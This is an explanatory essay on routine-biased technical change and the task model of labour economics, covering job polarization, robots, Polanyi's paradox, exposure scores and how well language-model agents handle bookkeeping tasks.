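# Routine-biased technical change and AI: why the model of routine work fails for language models and agents, and what could replace it

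## Jobs, tasks and machines: the ideas needed

Routine-biased technical change is the economic theory that computers and robots replace people in work that follows explicit rules and make people more valuable in work that does not. Economists developed it from the late 1990s onward to explain how computers had affected wages and employment. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write, diagnose and program, which the theory implied was work safe from automation.

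### One job, twenty-eight tasks

A bookkeeping clerk keeps a firm's financial records. O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of the tasks, skills and abilities in each occupation, lists 28 tasks in its O*NET OnLine entry for *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*. Clerks transfer figures between ledgers, reconcile bank records, prepare payroll, bank the cash and answer the telephone. Of the workers who answered O*NET's survey, 68% said that repeating the same tasks was extremely important in the job, and 86% said they were on the telephone every day.

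In this literature, a task is a unit of work that produces something, such as a reconciled account. A job is the bundle of tasks one person does, and an occupation is a group of jobs with much the same bundle. *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) reports 1,532,400 jobs in that occupation in the United States in 2025, with a median wage of $50,670.

The number of tasks in a job depends partly on who lists them. The 28 items on this list are uneven. One is clerks operating typewriters, another is complying with regulations, which is hardly a separate piece of work, and a third combines filing, telephone calls and correspondence.

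The table below compares four machines on six of the clerk's tasks: a 1990s computer with accounting software, an industrial robot, a chatbot, and an agent, meaning a language model that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. The entries are rough.

| Task | 1990s computer | Robot | Chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post and total typed-in figures | Yes | No | Only figures the clerk pastes in | Yes, by running the software |
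| Match the ledger to the bank statement | Yes, where entries agree exactly | No | Only records the clerk pastes in | Yes, opening both files itself |
| Decide which account an untidy invoice belongs to | No | No | Suggests an account | Reads the invoice and posts it |
| Find out why two records disagree | Flags the gap | No | Suggests causes | Searches the files for the cause, with frequent errors |
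| Answer a customer's question about a bill | No | No | Drafts a reply | Looks up the account and replies |
| Take the cash to the bank | No | Not from an ordinary office | No | No |

The robot's column is nearly empty because robots do physical work in controlled surroundings. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003), the founding paper of the theory, gives the example of moving a windshield into place on an assembly line. The computer's column stops where tasks begin to require judgement, as the theory predicts, but the other two columns continue past that point.

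### Substitutes, complements and a two-task example

A machine substitutes for a worker when it does a task in the worker's place, and complements the worker when it raises the value of the work the person still does. One machine often does both within a single job. Accounting software, for example, took over the addition, but it also produced far more totals, which created more work for people who could explain unusual ones.

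How much the remaining work gains depends on the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ, which measures how easily one input or task can replace another. It is the percentage by which users increase their use of one input relative to another when its relative price falls by one per cent.

Suppose that closing a month's books takes two equally important tasks, recording transactions and explaining discrepancies. The firm starts with 100 units of each and gets 100 units of output. Software then raises recording to 1,000 units while explaining stays at 100. With R for recording and E for explaining, the standard formula for output is

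Y = (½R^((σ−1)/σ) + ½E^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

which becomes the square root of R × E when σ is exactly one.

| Elasticity (σ) | Output | Value of one more unit of explaining | Share of output's value that explaining earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 100 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 182 | 1.65 | 91% |
| 1 | 316 | 1.58 | 50% |
| 2 | 433 | 1.04 | 24% |

When the elasticity of substitution is below one, the two tasks are complements. Ten times as much recording less than doubles output, and nearly all the value goes to the people who explain. When it is above one, recording can replace much of the explaining, so output rises much more and the explainers' share shrinks.

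At an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited free recording would raise output only to 200. Autor (2026), in the lecture slides *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the general result, which he credits to the economists Jones and Tonetti. If the elasticity σ is below one, unlimited automation of a task that makes up a share s of costs multiplies output by (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)). Here s is one half, so output doubles. Software is about 2% of US output, so at the same elasticity, infinitely productive AI in software alone would add only about 2%. The scarce task that limits output is called a bottleneck task.

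Autor, Levy and Murnane set the elasticity of substitution between routine and non-routine work at exactly one, and treated computers and people as perfect substitutes within routine work. The two assumptions are compatible. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) point out in *Tasks at work* that a person and a machine can be interchangeable in any given task and still be poor substitutes across the whole economy, because each specialises in what it does relatively well.

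### Why wages and headcount can move either way

Suppose an accounting firm's clerks take ten hours to close a client's books, and software removes four of them. If clients order the same number of closings, the firm needs 40% fewer clerk hours. But cheaper closings may attract more orders. If orders grow by two-thirds, total hours are unchanged, and if they grow by more, the firm hires. Bank tellers are a familiar example. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of Generative AI on Labor Markets* (2026) recounts how teller employment rose as cash machines spread, because banks opened more branches and tellers turned to explaining financial services. Teller employment fell later, when banking moved online.

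Wages also depend on who can do the tasks that are left. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares two occupations that looked alike forty years ago and that computers transformed. Since then, accounting clerks' wages have risen by 39% and their numbers have fallen by 32%, while inventory clerks' wages have fallen by 13% and their numbers have grown by 175%.

Their explanation is based on expertise, the knowledge that a task requires and that not every worker has. Software took over filing and basic arithmetic from accounting clerks and left them the difficult reconciliations, so fewer people qualified for the job and those who did earned more. Scanners and inventory systems took over tracking and pricing calculations from inventory clerks and left them counting and stocking. Many more people could do that work, so the wage fell. By the same logic, if the lost task needed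 about as much expertise as the remaining ones, the pool of qualified people stays the same and the wage changes only if demand does.

Autor and Thompson chose the two occupations for their contrast, so the pair proves little by itself, but they find the same pattern across 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018. Where required expertise rose by one standard deviation, wages rose by 18%. Acemoglu and colleagues studied 500 groups of US workers, defined by traits such as education, age and sex. When a group lost 10% of its tasks to automation between 1980 and 2016, its relative wage fell by 12% and its hours per person fell by 8.2%.

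The two results are compatible because one measures wages by occupation and the other by demographic group. A clerk who loses her job and takes a worse one drops out of the average wage for clerks, and her leaving may even raise it. She still counts in the average for women of her age and schooling. Automation can therefore raise an occupation's average wage while leaving many of its former workers worse off.

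### What the theory claimed and why it mattered

Routine-biased technical change is one application of the task model, in which each task goes to whichever worker or machine does it most cheaply. The price of computing fell enormously, so firms gave computers every routine task, meaning every task that a programmer could reduce to rules. Workers moved toward problem-solving and complex communication, which computers could not do and which cheap information made more productive. Some tasks that people find dull or easy are non-routine in this sense, such as driving through city traffic or reading a scrawled cheque.

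Economists already knew that firms with more computers employed more graduates, and called this skill-biased technical change, a term that described the pattern without explaining it. Autor, Levy and Murnane explained it by what computers do, and calculated that this could account for 60% of the estimated shift in US demand toward college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes in tasks within occupations that kept the same name, which data on job titles alone would have missed.

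The theory gave policymakers a rule of thumb about schooling, which was to teach people to do work that nobody could program a machine to do. According to the Congressional Research Service, more education was generally a way into work that new technology could not replace. The Service now says it is no longer clear which educational investments are safe, because generative AI can do some tasks that used to require years of study.

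### Programmed computers, language models and agents

Autor, Levy and Murnane trace the computer back to the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from punched cards. Computers are faster, but a programmer still has to specify beforehand what the machine does in every case it will meet. People cannot supply such instructions for much of what they know how to do, because that knowledge is tacit. The theory came to use the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell" to explain why computers could not do so much of people's work.

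Developers train a language model by adjusting billions of numerical settings until it predicts text well across an enormous body of examples, rather than by writing rules for it. These settings come to reflect regularities that no one has put into words. Autor and Thompson contrast this with an older diagnostic program built on ten variables, which could not detect that an eleventh mattered. A footnote in the 2003 paper described neural networks, fairly for the time, as a technology still under development that had played little part in the computer revolution.

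An agent is a language model running in a loop. Software sends the model a request and a list of tools. The model replies with the name of a tool and the instructions for using it. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the text, which the model rereads to choose its next step. The loop ends when the model replies without calling a tool. This lets an agent open the ledger and correct an entry itself, where a chatbot could tell the clerk how to do it.

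Agents do this unevenly. Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Accounting*, built ten fictional companies, each stopped at the end of a month, and had accountants write 160 tasks of the kind that bookkeepers do. The agents had 91 tools, including accounting software and e-mail. The best of nine models met 56.4% of the grading criteria, and no model met every criterion in all eight attempts on more than 2.6% of the tasks. By late November 2026 the top score on the test's public leaderboard, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, was 71.5% on a set of 100 tasks. Mercor still concludes that agents "cannot yet reliably close the books". The top accuracy is 91.1% on DualEntry's *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026), whose tasks are brief and take the leading model 18 seconds on average. DualEntry sells accounting software, so its result calls for some caution, but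 the gap between brief tasks and long ones is plausible.

Agents also make different mistakes from a programmed computer. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of building financial spreadsheets, some agents paid staff a full month's salary twice a month. Payroll software does not make that mistake once someone has entered the rule correctly, though unlike the agents it cannot start from a one-paragraph request. Misread instructions and missing professional judgement explained 85% of the strongest agents' failed attempts, while errors in building or delivering the spreadsheet explained only 13%.

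### Three ways the model can break down

People who say that the routine model has broken down can mean any of three things, and each calls for a different repair.

One problem is that the word "routine" no longer marks what machines can do. Under the 2003 definition, a task is routine if someone can write down its rules and a machine can perform it. These two properties go together for a programmed computer but not for a language model. Data entry is about the most routine work a clerk has, yet in the accounting test six of the nine models scored higher on variance analysis, which means explaining why figures differ from the budget. There were only 26 tasks of one kind and 28 of the other, and the data-entry tasks may simply have been harder, so this isn't evidence that machines are now better at non-routine work. It does suggest that knowing whether a task is routine is now little help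 in predicting whether an agent will succeed at it. A better label would fix this problem without changing the rest of the model.

A better label would not help if tasks depend on one another. Standard models assume that each task can be assigned to a person or a machine separately. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) rejects that assumption. Suppose the clerk codes an invoice, posts it and then reconciles the account, and each task takes her 20 minutes by hand. Checking the AI's work takes her 10 minutes, whether it has done one task or several in a row. By hand, the sequence takes an hour. If AI does the first two tasks, she spends 30 minutes. If it does the first and the last, she has to check twice and spends 40. AI does two of the three tasks in both cases, so a model that only counts tasks would predict the same saving.

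The remaining fault is in measurement. Much current research gives each occupation one score for its exposure to AI, roughly the share of its tasks that AI could speed up substantially, and then uses it for years. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Exposure Scores* that the most widely used scores record what one model could do in early 2023. Since then, twelve quarterly updates to the O*NET task list have re-rated some tasks, dropped others and added new ones. Even for tasks that really are independent, a score that was exactly right when calculated could mislead anyone who uses it three years later. The remedy is to measure repeatedly, or to model how the score changes as AI systems improve.

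## 1998 to 2013: computers and routine work

### The shrinking middle

In the late 1990s most labour economists described rising wage inequality as a race between education and technology. Universities turned out more graduates every year, but technology raised firms' demand for graduates faster, so their pay kept pulling ahead. Acemoglu and Autor (2010), in *Skills, Tasks and Technologies*, call the textbook version of this idea the canonical model. It has two kinds of worker, high-skilled and low-skilled, and technology makes one kind or the other more productive. Let H and L be the numbers of high- and low-skilled workers, A_H and A_L their productivity, w_H and w_L their wages, and σ the elasticity of substitution between them. The wage gap is then

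ln(w_H/w_L) = ((σ−1)/σ) ln(A_H/A_L) − (1/σ) ln(H/L).

A larger supply of graduates narrows the wage gap. If σ is above one, technology that favours graduates widens it. With small changes, the formula fits the return to schooling in the United States well through most of the twentieth century.

The canonical model fails to explain two facts. Real wages of low-skilled American men had been falling for decades, whereas in the model technical progress of either kind raises everybody's wage. Employment was also growing at both ends of the pay scale while the middle shrank, a pattern economists call job polarization. The losses fell on clerks, machine operators and craft workers, whose pay and schooling were about average, but if technology simply favoured skill, the lowest-paid jobs should have done worst. The model has only two groups of workers, so it cannot represent a shrinking middle.

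### The 2003 model, step by step

Autor and colleagues got round this by asking what computers do rather than whom they help. Their model has two inputs, routine and non-routine tasks, and firms combine them to make output Q:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β.

L_R and L_N are the amounts of routine and non-routine labour, C is computer capital, and β is the share of output's value that goes to non-routine tasks. The plus sign makes computers and routine labour perfect substitutes. The exponents fix the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of task at one, so more routine input makes non-routine work more valuable.

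The price of computer capital, ρ, falls for reasons outside the model. No firm will pay a person more than ρ for work that a computer does for ρ, so once firms use computers at all the routine wage equals the computer price:

w_R = ρ.

Firms buy routine input until the value of the last unit equals its price, so (1−β)θ^(−β) = ρ, where θ = (L_R + C)/L_N is the amount of routine input per unit of non-routine labour. A 1% fall in the computer price therefore raises θ by 1/β per cent. Non-routine workers then have more routine input, as a lawyer does when a bibliographic search takes minutes, and their wage, w_N = βθ^(1−β), rises. The ratio of the non-routine to the routine wage also rises by 1/β per cent.

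Each worker can produce either r units of routine work or n units of non-routine work, and chooses whichever pays more. A worker is indifferent when n/r equals w_R/w_N, the ratio of the routine wage to the non-routine wage. As this ratio falls, workers who are less suited to non-routine work also switch to it, and computers supply all of the additional routine input.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the size of these effects. There are 200 workers who can each do one unit of routine work, and their non-routine ability is spread evenly from 0 to 2. β is one half, and the computer price falls from 0.50 to 0.25.

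| | Computer price 0.50 | Computer price 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine wage per unit | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Non-routine wage per unit | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Workers in routine tasks | 100 | 25 |
| Workers in non-routine tasks | 100 | 175 |
| Computer capital, in units of routine work | 50 | 763 |
| Output | 150 | 394 |

Halving the computer price quadruples the wage ratio, because 1/β is 2. Most workers gain, and the 100 who already did non-routine work earn twice as much as before. But the 25 who stay in routine work lose half their pay, and another 25 move to non-routine work and still earn less than before, because they aren't good at it. In this economy, a quarter of the workforce is worse off even though output more than doubles.

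Assuming perfect substitution simplifies the algebra, but the conclusions require only that computers replace people more easily in routine tasks than in non-routine ones.

The model also implies that industries with the most routine work should buy the most computers. Autor and colleagues tested this by measuring the routine share of work in 140 US industries in 1960, before computers mattered, and comparing it with computer use in 1997. An industry with a routine share 10 percentage points higher in 1960 ranked, on average, about 19 places higher on a 100-place ranking of computer use in 1997. The difference is substantial and statistically significant, but routine share accounts for only a tenth of the variation in computer use between industries.

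### Four kinds of task

Routine tasks can be cognitive or manual, and so can non-routine ones, which gives the grid that most later research uses.

| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| **Cognitive** | Calculating a ledger balance, tallying a till. Computers replace people. | Solving a new problem, making a persuasive argument, managing staff. Computers make people more productive. |
| **Manual** | Fitting windshields, watching the temperature of a steel line. Computer-controlled machines replace people. | Driving through city traffic. Computers do little either way. |

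Autor and colleagues measured the tasks in each cell with the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, the predecessor of O*NET. Department of Labor examiners had watched people at work and rated more than 12,000 detailed occupations on 44 scales, and Autor and colleagues used five of them. For non-routine cognitive work, they used mathematical reasoning to measure analytic tasks and "direction, control, and planning" to measure interactive ones. They used a scale for work to set limits, tolerances or standards to measure routine cognitive tasks, finger dexterity for routine manual tasks, and eye-hand-foot coordination for non-routine manual tasks. They then converted each score to a percentile of the 1960 distribution, so that the average worker scored 50 in that year.

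Between 1970 and 1998, the average for interactive tasks rose by 11.5 points and the average for analytic tasks by 6.8. Routine cognitive work fell by 8.7 points and routine manual work by 4.3. Both routine measures had been rising in the 1960s. This timing is some of the best evidence that computers caused the shift, since a long drift towards office work or better schooling would have shown up earlier. The shift also appeared among both men and women and at every level of education, so the growing number of women and graduates in work cannot explain most of it.

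Non-routine manual work, in the bottom right cell, declined in every decade, and fastest in the 1960s, so something other than computers was reducing it. Autor and colleagues left it out of their formal model. Yet cleaners, porters and carers largely do this kind of work, and their jobs make up much of the growth at the low-paid end. The 2003 model explains why routine jobs shrank but does little to explain where the people who lost them went.

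### Three skill levels and two thresholds

Acemoglu and Autor's model has three groups of workers, low-, middle- and high-skilled, and a continuous range of tasks from 0 (the simplest) to 1 (the most complex). Each worker's skill level is fixed, but workers change tasks when wages or machines change. More skilled workers are relatively better at more complex tasks, and firms give each task to the group that can do it at the lowest cost.

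The result is two cut-off points on the line, I_L and I_H. Low-skilled workers do everything below I_L, high-skilled workers everything above I_H, and middle-skilled workers what lies between. At I_L the wage ratio of middle- to low-skilled workers equals the ratio of their productivity in that task, so a firm does not care which of them it hires, and the same holds at I_H for the other pair. In the simplest version customers spend equally on every task, so each group's share of total income is just the length of its stretch of the line. With M for the number of middle-skilled workers,

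w_H/w_M = ((1 − I_H)/(I_H − I_L)) × (M/H).

Suppose machines take over a fifth of all tasks, all from within the middle range. There are 30 low-skilled, 50 middle-skilled and 20 high-skilled workers, and the cut-offs start at 0.20 and 0.70. If the cut-offs stayed there, the middle-skilled workers would share 30% of income instead of 50%, and each would earn less than a low-skilled worker. At that pay, firms would start giving them the hardest of the low-skilled tasks and the easiest of the high-skilled ones. How far the cut-offs move depends on how quickly middle-skilled workers lose their advantage as tasks get easier or harder. In the table, the cut-offs settle at 0.17 and 0.75, and pay is shown as a multiple of average output per worker before the machines arrived.

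| Group | Share of tasks before | Pay before | Share of tasks after | Pay after, if output is unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled (30) | 20% | 0.67 | 17% | 0.57 |
| Middle-skilled (50) | 50% | 1.00 | 38% | 0.76 |
| High-skilled (20) | 30% | 1.50 | 25% | 1.25 |
| Machines | 0% | – | 20% | – |

Middle-skilled workers lose ground to both other groups. Low-skilled and high-skilled workers also receive smaller shares of income, because displaced middle-skilled workers now compete with them. Whether any group is worse off in absolute terms depends on how much the machines add to output. In this example, output has to grow by 18% for low-skilled workers to regain their old wage, by 20% for high-skilled workers and by 32% for middle-skilled workers. Low-skilled workers would have faced more of the competition if middle-skilled workers had found simple tasks easier to enter than complex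 ones. Automating middle-skilled tasks can therefore lower low-skilled pay even when machines take over no low-skilled tasks, a result the canonical model cannot produce.

Employment can also polarize in the model without any change in people's skills, because middle-skilled workers move into jobs at either end of the skill range. Acemoglu and Autor treat offshoring in the same way, with workers abroad competing for a range of tasks as machines do.

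### Measuring how routine a job is

Testing any of this across hundreds of occupations requires one number for each. The usual choice is the Routine Task Intensity index, or RTI, which Autor and the economist David Dorn used in a 2013 paper. It reduces the five scales from the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* to three: routine (the average of the two routine scales), abstract (the average of the two non-routine cognitive ones) and manual (eye-hand-foot coordination). Then

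RTI = ln(routine) − ln(abstract) − ln(manual).

The scores below are made up, on a scale from 0 to 10, but they are plausible ones.

| Occupation | Routine | Abstract | Manual | RTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping clerk | 7 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.95 − 1.10 + 0.69 = 1.54 |
| Manager | 3 | 8 | 1 | 1.10 − 2.08 − 0 = −0.98 |
| Taxi driver | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.69 − 0 − 1.79 = −1.10 |

Researchers usually rescale the results so that the average occupation scores zero and the standard deviation is one. If the raw average were 0.3 and the standard deviation 0.8, the clerk would score 1.55 and the manager −1.60.

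A single number can hide important differences between jobs. The taxi driver and the manager score as almost equally non-routine for different reasons, but the theory predicts that computers will make the manager more productive and have little effect on the driver. Logarithms also exaggerate small differences near zero. If an examiner had given the clerk 0.25 for manual work instead of 0.5, the index would jump to 2.23, although the clerk's routine work would be the same.

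Researchers also disagree about what the scales measure. Jeong and Lee (2024), in *Measuring Routine and Cognitive Task Indices Using Large Language Models*, cite a review that found about six ways to measure routine intensity, some better than others at predicting which occupations would shrink. Some critics object that the 2003 scales leave out repetitiveness, which most people would name first if asked what "routine" means. That objection is partly about words, since Autor and colleagues defined routine work by whether a machine could follow explicit rules for it. The objection to finger dexterity seems to me more than a quibble.

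 Surgeons need nimble fingers as well, and nobody has written down the rules of surgery.

Newer data do not settle the matter. The *Dictionary* suits the 1970s to the 1990s and covered service jobs thinly even then. Some researchers therefore use O*NET, but they must choose which variables to include and how to weight them, and one well-known index uses 96 of the 162 available. Jeong and Lee tried to avoid this choice by having two language models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, rate 23,825 O*NET task descriptions from 0 (non-routine) to 1 (routine). The models gave similar scores for resolving customer complaints (0.3 and 0.4) but disagreed about marking up page layouts for a printer (0.7 and 0.4). More seriously, the instructions told the models to score a task by how far current technology could automate it. If "routine" means "automatable today", the claim that machines replace routine work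 is true by definition. Jeong and Lee acknowledge that their scores rest on present-day technology and may not suit the years before 2000.

### Evidence from the United States and Europe

Acemoglu and Autor combined US census records with large household surveys going back to the 1960s. Sales, clerical, production, craft, operator and labourer jobs made up about 57% of employment in 1979 and about 46% in 2009. The deep recession of 2008 and 2009 eliminated many of these jobs, but their share had already fallen to about 49% by 2007.

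*Explaining job polarization* (Goos, Manning and Salomons, 2014), the standard study for Europe, covers 16 Western European countries from 1993 to 2010. It ranks 21 occupations by average wage and divides them into the four lowest-paid, nine in the middle and the eight highest-paid. The middle group's share of hours worked fell by 9.3 percentage points, of which 5.6 went to the highest-paid occupations and 3.7 to the lowest-paid. Office clerks and metalworkers lost roughly two points each. In an earlier version with data to 2006 (Goos, Manning and Salomons, 2011), the lowest-paid occupations gained share relative to the middle in all 16 countries, and the highest-paid did so everywhere except Portugal. These countries have very different unions, minimum wages and welfare states, so a national policy is an unlikely cause.

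Polarization could have causes other than computers, so the next step was to check whether more routine occupations lost more hours within the same industry. In the appendix to the 2014 article, Goos and colleagues compare occupations inside each industry, holding the industry's output and costs fixed. For each additional standard deviation of RTI, hours grew about 0.9% a year more slowly, or roughly 14% fewer hours after 17 years. The annual estimate ranges from 0.8% to 1.1% across several versions of the calculation. The effect was about the same in the 1990s and the 2000s, but stronger in the Nordic countries, Britain and Ireland as a group than in France, Germany and their neighbours.

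Offshoring is the main rival explanation. Its estimated effect is less than half as large as that of routine-biased technical change, and in some versions of the estimate it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two causes are hard to separate, though, because the occupations that firms can most easily move abroad also tend to be routine. The correlation between the measures of offshorability and routineness is 0.46.

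These estimates hold output fixed, but when routine tasks get cheaper, industries that use many of them can cut prices and sell more, which brings back some of the lost jobs. The 2011 version found that this effect reduced polarization but did not reverse it. All these studies also rank occupations, not individual workers, by pay. A highly paid senior clerk counts as a middle-wage worker, so a decline in middle-wage occupations is not quite the same as a decline in the number of people earning middle wages.

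### Pay that did not follow employment

The theory had predicted lower pay as well as fewer jobs. In the 2003 model, the wage for routine work equals the price of the computer that could do the same work, and Autor and colleagues cite an estimate that the real price of computing power had fallen more than a trillionfold. Nobody expected clerks' wages to fall that much, because the model simplified by treating computers as perfect substitutes for routine workers, and because people can leave for other work. But the wages of those who stayed should at least have fallen relative to other workers' wages.

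Relative wages often did not move with employment as the theory predicts. If computers change wages by changing the demand for tasks, occupations that gain employment should see their relative wages rise, and those that lose it should see them fall. In 2013 Lawrence Mishel, Heidi Shierholz and John Schmitt tested this for the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank close to the trade unions, and found little or no connection between the two, decade by decade. The institute had an interest in this result, since it has long preferred to explain inequality by policy and bargaining power, but others found the same. In *Expertise*, Autor, who helped invent the theory, and Thompson list half a dozen studies in which wages in routine-intensive occupations held up or moved inconsistently while employment in them contracted. Using their language-model index, Jeong and Lee similarly find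 that the relationship between routineness and pay stayed stable over five decades, although their scores are least reliable for the early decades.

Average pay may have risen partly because the lower-paid members of each occupation left. That does not explain why pay rose in some shrinking routine occupations and fell in others that looked equally exposed to computers. Autor and Thompson later traced this difference to the expertise that the remaining tasks required. By 2013 economists could use an occupation's routine score to make a reasonable guess about its future headcount, but the score was little help in predicting what its remaining workers would earn.

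## 2013 to 2022: robots, machine learning and the first doubts

### When machines take over more tasks

In the 2003 model, computers get cheaper, but the range of tasks they can do stays the same. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) models a different kind of progress, in which engineers automate tasks that only people could do before. People and machines divide a range of tasks, and automation increases the machines' share.

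The simplest version of this framework assumes that customers spend equally on every task. Let m be the share of tasks that machines do, K the number of machines and L the number of workers. Output is then

Y = (K/m)^m × (L/(1−m))^(1−m),

and workers as a group earn the share 1 − m of it. More generally,

labour share = (1−m)c_L^(1−σ) / [(1−m)c_L^(1−σ) + m·c_M^(1−σ)],

where c_L and c_M are the costs of having a person or a machine do one unit of a task, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is one, this reduces to 1 − m. When σ is 0.5, machines do half the tasks and a person costs 30% more than a machine, workers earn 53%, because customers cannot easily switch to the tasks that have become cheap.

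The average wage is the labour share multiplied by output per worker. It falls whenever automation cuts the share by more than it raises output. The table uses invented numbers, with 100 workers, 130 machines and σ equal to one.

| | Before | Machines take over a tenth of all tasks | People then gain new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that people do | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| Output | 218 | 228 | 233 |
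| Average wage | 1.31 | 1.14 | 1.40 |
| Earnings per machine | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.72 |

In the middle column, output rises by 5% and the wage falls by 13%. The loss of tasks is the displacement effect, which here cuts the labour share by a sixth. The opposing productivity effect arises because automation lowers costs, so customers buy more and firms need more of the work that people still do. The last column adds the reinstatement effect, where new tasks appear that people do better than machines. Its figures are based on the assumptions that the new tasks replace old ones that machines were doing and that people are twice as productive in them.

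Wages fall in this example because the number of machines is fixed at 130. If firms could buy any number at the original price of 0.67, they would use 223 and the wage would rise to 1.49. With the number fixed, and starting from the first column, automating a task raises wages only if a person costs more than five times as much as a machine in that task. Automation is therefore worst for workers when it saves little money. Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates suggest that the supply of robot services is fairly inelastic, partly because much of the cost of robots goes to local specialists who install and program them.

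These formulas don't require the automated tasks to be routine. The boundary moves when a machine becomes able to do a task at lower cost, whatever the reason, so the same algebra would apply to a machine that wrote legal briefs. Unlike the routine theory, the framework doesn't explain which tasks will be automated next.

### What industrial robots did to local jobs

Robots offered a good test because statisticians count them. The International Federation of Robotics counts only reprogrammable machines that can do several manual tasks without an operator, which excludes looms, cranes and lifts. Between 1993 and 2007 the number of robots in the United States and western Europe grew fourfold. The American increase was about one robot per thousand workers, and carmakers owned 38% of the stock.

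Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work. They calculated each zone's exposure to robots from its mix of 19 industries before the robots arrived. If an industry employs a fifth of a zone's workers and adds ten robots per thousand workers nationally, it contributes two robots per thousand to the zone's exposure. American firms might buy robots for reasons that would affect jobs anyway, such as a labour dispute, so the main estimates use only the part of adoption that American industries shared with European ones, which were further ahead.

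One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of a commuting zone's population in work by 0.39 percentage points and hourly wages by 0.77%, relative to other zones. The fall in employment was about six jobs per robot. In the paper's model, about two-thirds of the fall in demand for labour came from local businesses such as shops, builders and personal services, whose customers had less to spend.

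The national effect is smaller because other places benefit from cheaper goods. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that it lowers the employment rate by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%, a loss of 3.3 jobs per robot and about 400,000 jobs in total. These estimates are less certain than the local ones because they depend on a model in which a robot does the work of three people and cuts costs by 30%.

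The local result holds up fairly well. The most exposed zones were not already doing worse between 1970 and 1990, and leaving out Detroit makes little difference. Extending the period to 2014 cuts the employment estimate by 40% but raises the wage estimate by about as much, perhaps because falling pay eventually brought some jobs back. The results for Europe are different. *Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023) cites work across 17 countries that found higher productivity and little sign of lower local demand for labour. It also cites an estimate that robots make up less than 0.3% of spending on equipment, so robots alone cannot explain much of what happened to wages.

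Machinists, assemblers, welders and other routine manual workers lost the most jobs, as the routine theory predicts. But Acemoglu and Restrepo were surprised to find no gain for people with master's degrees or doctorates, although the theory implies that highly educated workers should gain. Computers and other information technology, by contrast, showed no negative effect on local employment or wages.

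The same two economists studied automation as a whole in a 2022 article, *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality*. It uses the 500 groups of workers described earlier, and estimates how many tasks each group lost from how far labour's share of income fell in the industries where its members worked and how much routine work they did there. It attributes between 50% and 70% of the change in the US wage structure from 1980 to 2016 to falling relative wages among groups that did routine work in fast-automating industries. To calculate this, the economists had to assume that firms automate only routine tasks. That was reasonable for 1980 to 2016, but it means that their estimate, unlike the framework behind it, cannot be applied to a machine that does other kinds of work.

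### Polanyi's paradox

The standard explanation for why machines could do only routine tasks was that much of what people know is tacit, so programmers have no rules to write down. Autor (2014), in *Polanyi’s Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, named this obstacle Polanyi's paradox. People rely on tacit knowledge when they crack an egg on the edge of a bowl, recognise a bird from a glimpse or write a persuasive paragraph.

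This also explains why it was easier to program computers to do arithmetic than to tidy a closet. People invented arithmetic and logic as formal procedures, so the rules were already written down. Eyesight, balance and common sense evolved, so engineers who want to copy them have to work out the rules from scratch.

Wladawsky-Berger (2014) summarises two ways round the paradox that Autor discussed. One is to simplify the machine's surroundings so that it needs less judgement, as a factory does when it brings every car body to the same spot for a welding robot. The other is machine learning, in which developers fit a program to examples of a task done correctly. With enough photographs of birds labelled by species, the program can distinguish a finch from a sparrow, though its developers may be no more able than a birdwatcher to explain how. Developers later built language models by fitting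 programs to text in the same way.

Autor recognised this in 2014, but thought the obstacles to replacing people in work that needs flexibility and common sense remained immense. Two years later AlphaGo, a program by Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of the board game Go, four games to one. Strong players often cannot say why a move looks right, but AlphaGo's developers did not need them to explain, because the program learned from records of past games and from playing against itself.

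Machine learning therefore undermined a step in the argument well before language models. It had been safe to infer that no machine could do a task if nobody could state its rules. Now a machine might do it if somebody had enough examples and a way to mark the answers. In practice, most work was still protected from automation, because each system did one narrow task and few tasks in an ordinary office come with a hundred thousand marked examples.

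### Four attempts to score jobs without the word "routine"

Once the old boundary was in doubt, researchers began to score jobs by what the new technology could do. The first were Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford, whose 2013 working paper estimated the probability of computerisation for 702 US occupations. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, asking whether a computer with enough data could do the job's tasks. They then trained a classifier on those labels and nine O*NET variables to score the rest. The variables covered dexterity in awkward places, originality and social skill, which they thought would be hard to automate. On this view, work that relied on persuading people might be safe, but other work could be automated even if no one had written rules for it.

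Frey and Osborne's best-known estimate is that 47% of US employment was in occupations with a probability of computerisation above 70%. They put the probability for bookkeeping clerks at 98%. Acemoglu and Restrepo object that one can learn little about total employment from such figures, because they leave out how other industries and occupations respond.

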